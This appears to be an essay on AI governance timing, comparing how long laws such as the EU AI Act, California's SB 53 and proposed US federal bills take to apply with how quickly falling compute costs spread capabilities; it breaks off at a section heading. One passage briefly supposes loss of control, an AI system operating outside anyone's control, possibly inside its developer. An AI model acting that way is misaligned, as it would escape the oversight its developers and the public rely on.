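# Can AI rules be in place before a risk arrives? Slow legislation, fast diffusion and the limits of chip controls

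## What it means for a rule to arrive in time

Many governments are writing laws for artificial intelligence (AI) while the technology changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that the strongest AI systems get noticeably better from one month to the next, whereas a major law usually takes years to go from first draft to practical effect. This comparison is too general to show whether a given rule will come too late, because that depends on when a particular thing becomes possible, for whom, and how long the rule takes.

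A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers create capabilities mainly by training a model, which means adjusting its numerical parameters on large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and developers can often get better results from the same model by using more of it. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute, so when it rises, the same capability takes less compute to produce. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and few organisations can afford to be first.

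Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many other people. A company can sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the parameters on its own machines, or it can publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A follower can also reproduce part of a leader's performance through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. How a capability spreads matters for lawmaking because a company can restrict or withdraw an online service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

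### Why control tends to come late

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs the "pacing problem". Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the gap was widening because technologies were developing faster while gridlocked legislatures, overburdened agencies and slow courts were, if anything, losing speed. As a result, some problems fall under outdated frameworks and others have no meaningful oversight. The volume that contains this chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), includes an American example of an outdated framework. Congress tied states' clean-air duties to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically.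 Slow lawmaking was hardly the problem in that case, since lawmakers could have foreseen the change from their own statute.

Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, pointed out that people who complain of law failing to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, added that the image of a race wrongly treats law and technology as two objects at measurable stages of progress. An observer can date only the day a new form of conduct becomes possible and the day a court or legislature clarifies or amends the law that applies to it.

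In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why acting sooner is hard. He called the problem the dilemma of control, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, young technologies keep changing, and their effects show only once people deploy them at scale and adapt to them. Deployment also creates companies, workers and users with an interest in carrying on, who resist the controls that the new knowledge would support.

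Industrial democracies have cut many forms of pollution and run civil aviation with very few fatal accidents, so the dilemma does not make every attempt at control futile. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new technologies often cause harm through old mechanisms. An unfamiliar factory, for example, still emits familiar pollutants, whose effects regulators can predict. Control has proved harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the technology, like general-purpose AI, is a diffuse and weakly defined set of abilities.

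Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" for AI. Systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The evidence is slow because tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use, developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can examine. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that detailed mandates for a young technology can freeze early assumptions into law.

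Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices they could correct, so that less would depend on an accurate forecast. Genus and Stirling find that later writers cite his dilemma far more than they engage with these remedies.

### Two arrival dates and a test

The rule delay is the time from recognising a risk to having an enforced rule against it. It has five stages, which can overlap:

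- Recognition: officials learn of a possible risk and come to accept that it calls for a rule.
- Drafting: they or others write down who must do what, and above which limits.
- Enactment: a legislature, or an agency with delegated powers, negotiates the text and adopts it.
- Implementation: authorities write the detailed standards and hire staff, and companies prepare, until the duties begin to apply.
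- Enforcement: an authority checks compliance and can impose consequences for breaches.

Announcements come early in this sequence, and Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on AI-driven robots, does not count public statements and preliminary consultations as a response. Even an enacted law may not fully apply yet. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and some of its duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Liu adds that officials may respond quickly to the deployments they can see and still be far behind if only a small share of deployments is reported to them.

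The diffusion lag is the time between the day the first system with a given capability exists and the day that capability becomes available to a stated wider group, such as paying customers or anyone with a good computer. Legal problems can begin well before the later date. *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), a post on a law-and-technology blog, gives the example of in vitro fertilisation, where the first lawsuit over harm to an embryo arose from conduct in 1973, about five years before the first birth. Wide use then makes such problems more urgent.

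A rule is in time if its starting date plus the rule delay falls before the relevant arrival date. Let *S* be the starting date, when recognition begins, *R* the rule delay and *A* the relevant arrival date. The test is then

*S* + *R* < *A*

If the first system can already cause the risk, *A* is the date of that system, *A*₁. If the risk requires wider access, *A* is *A*₂ = *A*₁ + *L*, where *L* is the diffusion lag.

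Suppose lawmakers start on the day the first system appears, so that *S* = *A*₁. They have already missed the first date. They meet the second if *A*₁ + *R* < *A*₁ + *L*, or *R* < *L*, which means they have only the diffusion lag in which to act. Lawmakers who start from a forecast, *F* months before the first system appears, gain *F* months on both dates. Those who notice the system only *D* months after it exists, perhaps because the developer was using it internally, lose *D* months on both.

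| When lawmaking starts | In time for the first system if | In time for wide access if |
|---|---|---|
| *F* months before the first system | *R* < *F* | *R* < *F* + *L* |
| On the day of the first system | never | *R* < *L* |
| *D* months after the first system | never | *R* < *L* − *D* |

Suppose a rule takes 36 months to make and the diffusion lag is 12 months. Lawmakers who wait for the first system before starting will finish two years after wide access. They would have to start more than 24 months before the first system exists to finish before wide access, and more than 36 months before it exists to finish before the system arrives.

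When a forecast looks that far ahead, the capability may never come, in which case companies have to comply with a pointless duty, or it may come sooner than expected and use up the margin. It may also take a form that the drafters did not foresee, as happened with the AI Act. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no definition of general-purpose AI and addressed only systems built for specific purposes. Although the Commission had started before ChatGPT existed, negotiators were still fighting over how to treat frontier models in the final weeks of talks in December 2023. An early start helps only if the text covers the capability that arrives or can be amended quickly.

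The test also shows that the contrast between monthly progress and yearly lawmaking leaves out the date at which a given capability arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that contrast as τ(capability) < τ(response), meaning that important changes to deployed systems come at shorter intervals than the time needed to assess them and respond adequately. They caution that this inequality alone does not show that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment. A law that takes three years can precede a capability that is five years away, however many smaller improvements come in between, while even three months is too long if criminals already have the capability.

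Emborg sorts the remedies into faster oversight and slower development or deployment, and notes that a government can pursue both. In the symbols above, faster oversight reduces *R*, slower development delays *A*₁, and slower deployment lengthens *L*.

### Which date matters for which risk

Some risks can arise from a single system built by a single developer. Loss of control, in which an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, could in principle begin inside the company that built the system, before any customer has used it. A developer or government could also misuse a capability that nobody else has yet. The diffusion lag gives lawmakers no extra time to prepare for these risks, so a rule made in reaction to the first system comes too late.

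Other risks grow with the number of people who have access. Examples include fraud with AI-generated voices, non-consensual intimate images, and the risk that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Lawmakers can use the diffusion lag here, but they need to measure it to the first group able and willing to do the harm, and that lag can be much shorter than the lag to everyone. A flood of petty scams requires very many people to have the tool, but a single criminal gang is enough to attack a hospital network, and it may get access long before the general public does.

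Lawmakers have little time to prepare for risks that arrive before a capability diffuses, but few organisations to supervise, while for risks that arrive afterwards they have more time but many more organisations to supervise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of nuclear power's safety record to the danger being concentrated in a relatively small number of facilities, which technically competent organisations run and engineers can protect with several layers of safeguards. A duty on a handful of frontier developers could work similarly. But once an open-weight model with the same capability is in circulation, a duty on its original developer no longer reaches most of the people using it. Bengio and colleagues observe that copying and modification outside controlled environments make misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

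A late rule can still be useful. Carmakers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators eventually made them clean up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts such cases as successes, provided that nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. A late rule against AI-assisted fraud can still protect people from later scams. Timing matters most for risks like an engineered pandemic, where it is much less clear what a late rule could do.

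### When a law already applies

The test applies to new rules, which many new technologies do not need. An electric can opener, for example, saves time but requires no new statute. Bennett Moses observed in 2003 that all conduct is subject to law, so killing is murder whether it is done with bare hands or the latest device. Rapid change in a technology does not by itself make a law obsolete. Where an existing prohibition covers what someone does with an AI system, the rule was in force before the system existed.

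In her 2007 article, Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four types. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the technology. They may be unsure how existing rules apply to it. Those rules may inappropriately include or exclude the new conduct, or may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Only a special law has to be written from scratch, and courts can often resolve uncertainty, because a judge cannot decline a case just because the technology is new. For example, it was unclear whether a contract accepted by telex followed the rule for letters or the rule for telephone calls until an English court chose the rule for telephone calls in 1955.

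*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this reasoning much further. It argues that the general tools of the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, are the most powerful means of governing technological change, and that statutes written for a particular technology are brittle and entrench established firms. The concern about brittleness has merit. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, is one such rule, and developers can now raise capability by using more compute at inference instead. A general duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a number that can go out of date.

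AI companies are already subject to general law, including tort, criminal and contract law, as Bengio and colleagues note, but harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Lawsuits also usually follow an injury. That may be adequate when the maker of a defective product can pay for the damage, but it works poorly when the harm is too large for any company to compensate or when nobody can identify the attacker. For those risks, a government would want specific duties, such as testing a model before release, in force before the harm occurs.

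## Why an AI law takes years to write and apply

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and most of the duties on "high-risk" AI systems will begin on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years later. In California, companies had to obey SB 53, a law on frontier models, less than a year after a state senator introduced it. Both periods leave out earlier work. The Commission had worked on its proposal for more than a year before publishing it, and California's legislature had spent most of 2024 on an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

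### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020, consulted on it, and proposed a law 14 months after the paper. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the European Parliament and the Council (ministers of the member states) each adopt a position on the Commission's draft and then negotiate a common text. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Parliament had lost time at the start because several committees wanted to lead work on the draft, and it chose two to lead jointly only in December 2021, more than seven months after the proposal.

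Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, almost 32 months after the proposal. Lawyers then edited the text, translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages, and both institutions voted again. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, nearly eight months after the deal.

EU lawmakers turned to general-purpose models late. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the ministers adopted a position that dealt with such models only in outline. Parliament then wrote duties for their developers into its own version. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to fit generative models into the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for voluntary codes of conduct instead, arguing that binding rules would hold back European developers. The duties stayed binding and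 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could fine developers for breaching them only from 2 August 2026.

The gap between ChatGPT's release and a binding duty is 32 months, and the gap to an enforceable one is 44 months. This is quick by EU standards, and was possible only because a bill was already in progress when the technology changed. If the Commission had started a separate law in December 2022, it would first have needed time to consult and draft.

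Each group of duties in the Act has its own starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed two of these dates in July 2026.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment | Months from the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 45 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 51 |
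| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

Of the 79 months for high-risk uses, about 39 came before the law entered into force and 40 come after, so a faster Parliament and Council could have shortened only the first half of the delay.

For some systems the wait is longer than the table suggests. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The amendment clarifies that a company that lawfully sells a single copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change, but only by 2 August 2030, more than nine years after the proposal.

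### How missing standards held up the duties

In the amendment's preamble, EU legislators gave two reasons for the postponement. Technical standards and their possible substitutes were late, and member states were late in setting up the required national authorities.

Standards matter so much because EU legislators write product requirements in general terms and leave the detail to European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, where committees of experts work by consensus. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness in a high-risk system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell from that word which tests to run or what score is good enough. A harmonised standard is meant to answer such questions, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, companies would still have to meet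 the requirement, but each would have to devise its own proof of compliance and hope that the regulator accepted it.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing, but according to the preamble, these were also late, as was alternative guidance. Delays in setting up the national framework for assessing and certifying systems added to the burden on companies. The work had to be done in sequence, so early delays held up everything that depended on it.

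The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the online compliance guide *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The EU can evidently finish a law in about eight months when a fixed date is approaching and most of those involved want the same result, which in this case was more delay.

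The same amendment contains a rule that took effect much faster, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amending law. Companies did not need a new European standard to understand what the ban was about, although they are expected to take "reasonable and adequate" safety measures where misuse is foreseeable. Even so, the European Union acted only after "nudification" apps had spread, which legislators gave as their reason for acting.

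Late standards may not have been the whole reason for the postponement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the Commission's proposal as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. Both explanations can be true. The standards were missing, but legislators could have applied the duties on schedule and told regulators to be lenient at first, or used the extra months to fund the work. Under the preamble, the Commission should have the supporting material ready "in due time". One piece, guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

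Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European AI experts in mid-2024, when the Act was about to enter into force. The experts largely agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on a law's scope or technical details. The panel was small (29 of the 203 people invited answered at least one of the two rounds) and included almost nobody from industry. But they gave this answer before the standards bodies missed their deadline, and the next two years proved them right.

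### Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, drawing on a tracker by the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills and that none became law. Congress did pass AI provisions inside larger bills, such as the annual defence authorisation. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (December 2025) lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

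The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Senators introduced the first version in June 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended, its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal procedures, so the removal requirement took effect 23 months after the first bill was introduced. Like the EU's ban on nudification, the act dealt with a harm that had visible victims and that few people defended.

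Bills on frontier models face harder obstacles. Each chamber sends a bill to the committees responsible for its subject, where most bills die without a vote. An AI bill that creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, sets technical standards and changes who can sue whom falls under at least three House committees, and each can rewrite its part or not act on it. In the Senate, a bill that survives committee usually needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Both chambers then have to pass identical text, and the president has to sign it.

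Events in 2026 show that Congress can work on several AI proposals without passing a law. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. Seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September Senate negotiators were working on a different draft, which included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would also have overridden state laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat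 on the Senate Commerce Committee, issued her own framework, which included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

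| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status, December 2026 | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan; Rep. Obernolte is no longer formally on it | Revised bill | Independent organisations check developers; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | New bill | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; binding standards; liability for models' unintended actions |

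The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and the only one that would let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and draft text about two weeks later. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this wait the draft's biggest problem.

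The 18 months would also begin only after enactment, and the bill is not close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Even if the sponsors introduced the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new Congress and the president signed it that day, most of its measures would not start until July 2028.

A more realistic allowance for enactment is hard to find because nobody seems to have systematically measured how long AI bills take to become law. The nearest thing is a footnote in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026). The study covered 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents by the risks and economic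 sectors they covered and by how detailed they were. The researchers then compared this coverage with 272 experts' judgments of which sectors were most vulnerable.

The researchers treat time as a side issue, but note that several measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment. They give no average, only three examples, of 435, 445 and 664 days. The measures were an initiative against human trafficking, AI training for government purchasing staff and a research fellowship in flood forecasting. None of them imposes a duty on AI developers. The examples also exclude bills that Congress never passed. They are best used as a rough minimum for uncontroversial measures. If the SAFE AI Act took 435 days from January 2027, it would become law in March 2028 and most of its measures would start in September 2029.

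Of the 684 documents in the study, 123 mention the risk that AI systems have dangerous capabilities, and only 40 of those describe concrete measures against it in any detail. Some documents require an agency to draw up a roadmap without giving criteria for judging it. After such a law passes, someone still has to write the actual rule, which adds to the delay.

### Agencies and courts

In the United States, a federal agency usually writes the detailed rules needed to apply a law, through a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes and explains a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, typically for 30 to 60 days, and must answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. For important rules, it also estimates costs and benefits, and the White House reviews the text. The comment period is a small part of the total time, most of which goes into assembling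 evidence and arguments that will hold up in court.

The best official figures come from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. In 2009 it traced 16 rules at several agencies and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it looked at 58 significant workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued between 1981 and 2010. These took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and experts blamed added procedural requirements, changing priorities and the high standard of proof that courts demand. Eighteen months is near the fast end of both ranges. Neither sample represents all federal rules, many of which are routine, but a safety standard for frontier models would be more like these cases than like a routine update.

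Even after an agency issues a final rule, companies can ask a court to strike it down because the agency reasoned badly or exceeded its powers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. For example, the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in April 2024, but a court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025. An AI regulator would run the same risk if its statute did not spell out its powers.

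Presidents can move much faster on their own. They can introduce rules within weeks, but they or their successors can drop them just as quickly. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest models. The department did not propose a regular rule for this reporting until September 2024, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The current White House is also setting short deadlines. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

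### The states

California's SB 53 is the strongest evidence that a legislature can act quickly. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

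The count should start in February 2024, though, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safeguards, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and created a new state board. The legislature passed it that August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not their use was risky. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and in July Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53, which until then had mainly covered whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. SB 53 would hardly have passed so smoothly without SB 1047 before it.

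New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law.

| Law | Count starts | First duty applies | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 alone | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
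| California, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms' duty | June 2024 | May 2026 | 23 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |

A narrow American law therefore seems to take about two years, counting failed attempts, which is less than half the time the EU took for general-purpose models. Part of the difference is political. A single party controls the legislature and the governor's office in both California and New York, while a federal bill usually needs votes from both parties and an EU law needs a broad majority of national governments. The states could also copy a shared model, which leaves drafters less to argue about. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Federal drafters have used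 this model too, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June 2026 draft with the California and New York laws.

The rest of the difference comes from what the laws require. SB 53 obliges companies to disclose their own safety practices and keep to them, which many frontier developers were already doing voluntarily. An existing emergency office receives incident reports and the attorney general handles lawsuits, so the duties could start without waiting for a new agency to hire staff. No official has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, came closer to requiring that. The state laws show that disclosure duties can be in force within one or two years, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a state would need for binding safety tests, which the SAFE AI Act proposes.

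Even a simple law takes work to implement after it passes. In November 2026, more than a year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examined the choices California had to make in implementing it. The federal government could also undo some of the states' progress. CSIS notes that the government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

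### Which delays are worth having

Some of this time is useful. The Commission's consultation in 2020 came before anyone had much experience with regulating AI, and the 32 months of negotiation that followed added duties for general-purpose models to the original draft. A shorter procedure would have ended before ChatGPT appeared and left the EU with a law that did not account for it. However, consultation need not take years. Researchers, experts and civil society groups had seven weeks to improve the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited them with doing so in a statement in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

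Companies also have a legitimate need for time to comply, but the periods allowed vary so much that custom or bargaining must explain part of them. California gave companies three months between the law's signing and the start of their duties, and New York gave them about a year. The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months for most of its measures. The EU first allowed two years for high-risk uses, then extended this to 40 months. Thousands of small firms that sell high-risk systems need longer than a handful of frontier developers with large legal departments. For those developers, California's three months is a useful benchmark, at least for duties that resemble what they already do.

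Missing standards only partly justified the delay. Legal certainty is valuable, and a duty that nobody knows how to meet mostly produces paperwork. But the Commission knew in 2023 which standards it needed, and the work went to committees whose members mostly had other jobs. More money and full-time staff would probably have shortened the EU's 16-month postponement of its rules for high-risk uses. The same is true of the national authorities that member states set up late. The EU itself calls on the Commission, in the amendment's preamble, to give its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do its work "within reasonable timeframes".

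Disputes over who has authority are the easiest delays to do without. Parliament's committees spent seven months deciding who would lead on the AI Act, which did not improve it, although ministers were working on their own position in the meantime, so the net delay was shorter. In the United States, the dispute of this kind that has caused the most delay is over whether a federal law should override state laws. This is a serious constitutional and commercial question, since companies want a single set of rules and states want to keep their powers. But it has little to do with how to test a model, and it has held up drafts that otherwise had much in common.

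How much lobbying delays a law is harder to measure. Newsom's veto moved California's first duties for frontier developers from January 2025 to January 2026, and industry opposition surely played some part in it. But the state used the year to gather expert advice, and several companies could accept the bill that followed. The delay mattered less than the loss of SB 1047's outside audits and mandatory safeguards, which the later bill left out.

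The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act probably allow for several kinds of delay. A new regulator would have to hire evaluators who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and write standards for a field where tests are still unreliable. Some duties require neither evaluators nor standards. Companies could start reporting incidents to the Commerce Department within weeks of enactment, much as they already do in California, while the department was still recruiting.

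## How quickly the cost of developing a given capability falls

In 2017, training a program to recognise photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in computing. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain why a capability tends to spread even if its first developer shares nothing. Once the price falls far enough, others can train a similar model themselves. This is usually the slow route, because people can often buy access to a finished model or download one, so the time it takes is close to an upper limit on the diffusion lag.

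### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues divide the path from a budget to a trained model into two steps. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations a developer can buy with *i* dollars. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts those operations into performance. Performance *p* is therefore

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means something engineers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability, such as writing working programs, appears once performance passes a certain level. They also assume that the developer has enough data.

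As chips get cheaper per operation and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), so the companies with the largest budgets benefit too.

Suppose a large AI company, a smaller firm and a university group each keep their budgets constant. The large company is the first to train a model that can find and exploit software flaws. A few years later the cost has fallen enough for the smaller firm to do the same, but by then the large company has a model with another new capability. The university group is the last to get a flaw-finding model. In practice the leaders have also raised their budgets, which widens the gap. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in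 2023.

The deadline for a rule about flaw-finding models depends only on the access effect. A better model elsewhere doesn't help a hospital under attack unless someone uses it to defend the hospital. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

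Leaders can also reach a performance ceiling, where further improvement is impossible or useless. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when its model can recognise rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. Leaders then no longer have a better model to use for defence, although smaller developers reach a given capability on the same date as they would have without the ceiling.

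### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but a simple formula gives the waiting time. Suppose the first model with some capability costs *C* dollars to train, and the cost of repeating it falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. A developer with a budget of *B* dollars can afford it once *C*/*g*ᵗ has fallen to *B*, which happens when

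*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

For a developer with $1 million to afford a model that costs $100 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or 1.41-fold a year. According to older estimates, algorithmic efficiency in language models rose about 2.8-fold a year. Together, these gains cut costs about fourfold a year (*g* = 4), so the wait is ln 100/ln 4, or about 3.3 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which raises *g* to 8.5 and shortens the wait to about 2.2 years.

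| Developer's budget | Necessary fall in cost | Wait if *g* = 4 | Wait if *g* = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 100-fold | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| $100,000 | 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |
| $10,000 | 10,000-fold | 6.6 years | 4.3 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the starting price, so a much higher price adds little to it. If the first model cost $500 million instead of $100 million, the developer with $1 million would wait only nine months longer at the faster rate.

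A developer with $1 million would need to wait 40 months to catch up at the slower rate and 26 at the faster one, which is in the same range as the time it takes to put rules for frontier models in place. California's first duties took 23 months, counting from SB 1047, and would have arrived just in time even at the faster rate. A law that took 51 months, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models did, would be about one year late at the slower rate and two years late at the faster one. The SAFE AI Act would take about 32 months if Congress passed it in 435 days, so it would be in time only at the slower rate. A developer with $10 million, which many companies and most governments could find, would catch up before any of these laws was in force.

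The formula counts only the cost of computing for one successful training run. A follower also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, which lengthens the wait. But if the follower doubled its budget every year, the wait at the faster rate would shrink from 2.2 years to 1.6.

Some capabilities are cheap to develop from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. At GPT-3's price per operation, that is about $5,000. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools for designing biological molecules could help someone develop a weapon. Lawmakers get practically no extra time to prepare for a capability like this, because it is affordable even before computing costs fall.

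### How researchers measured the rate

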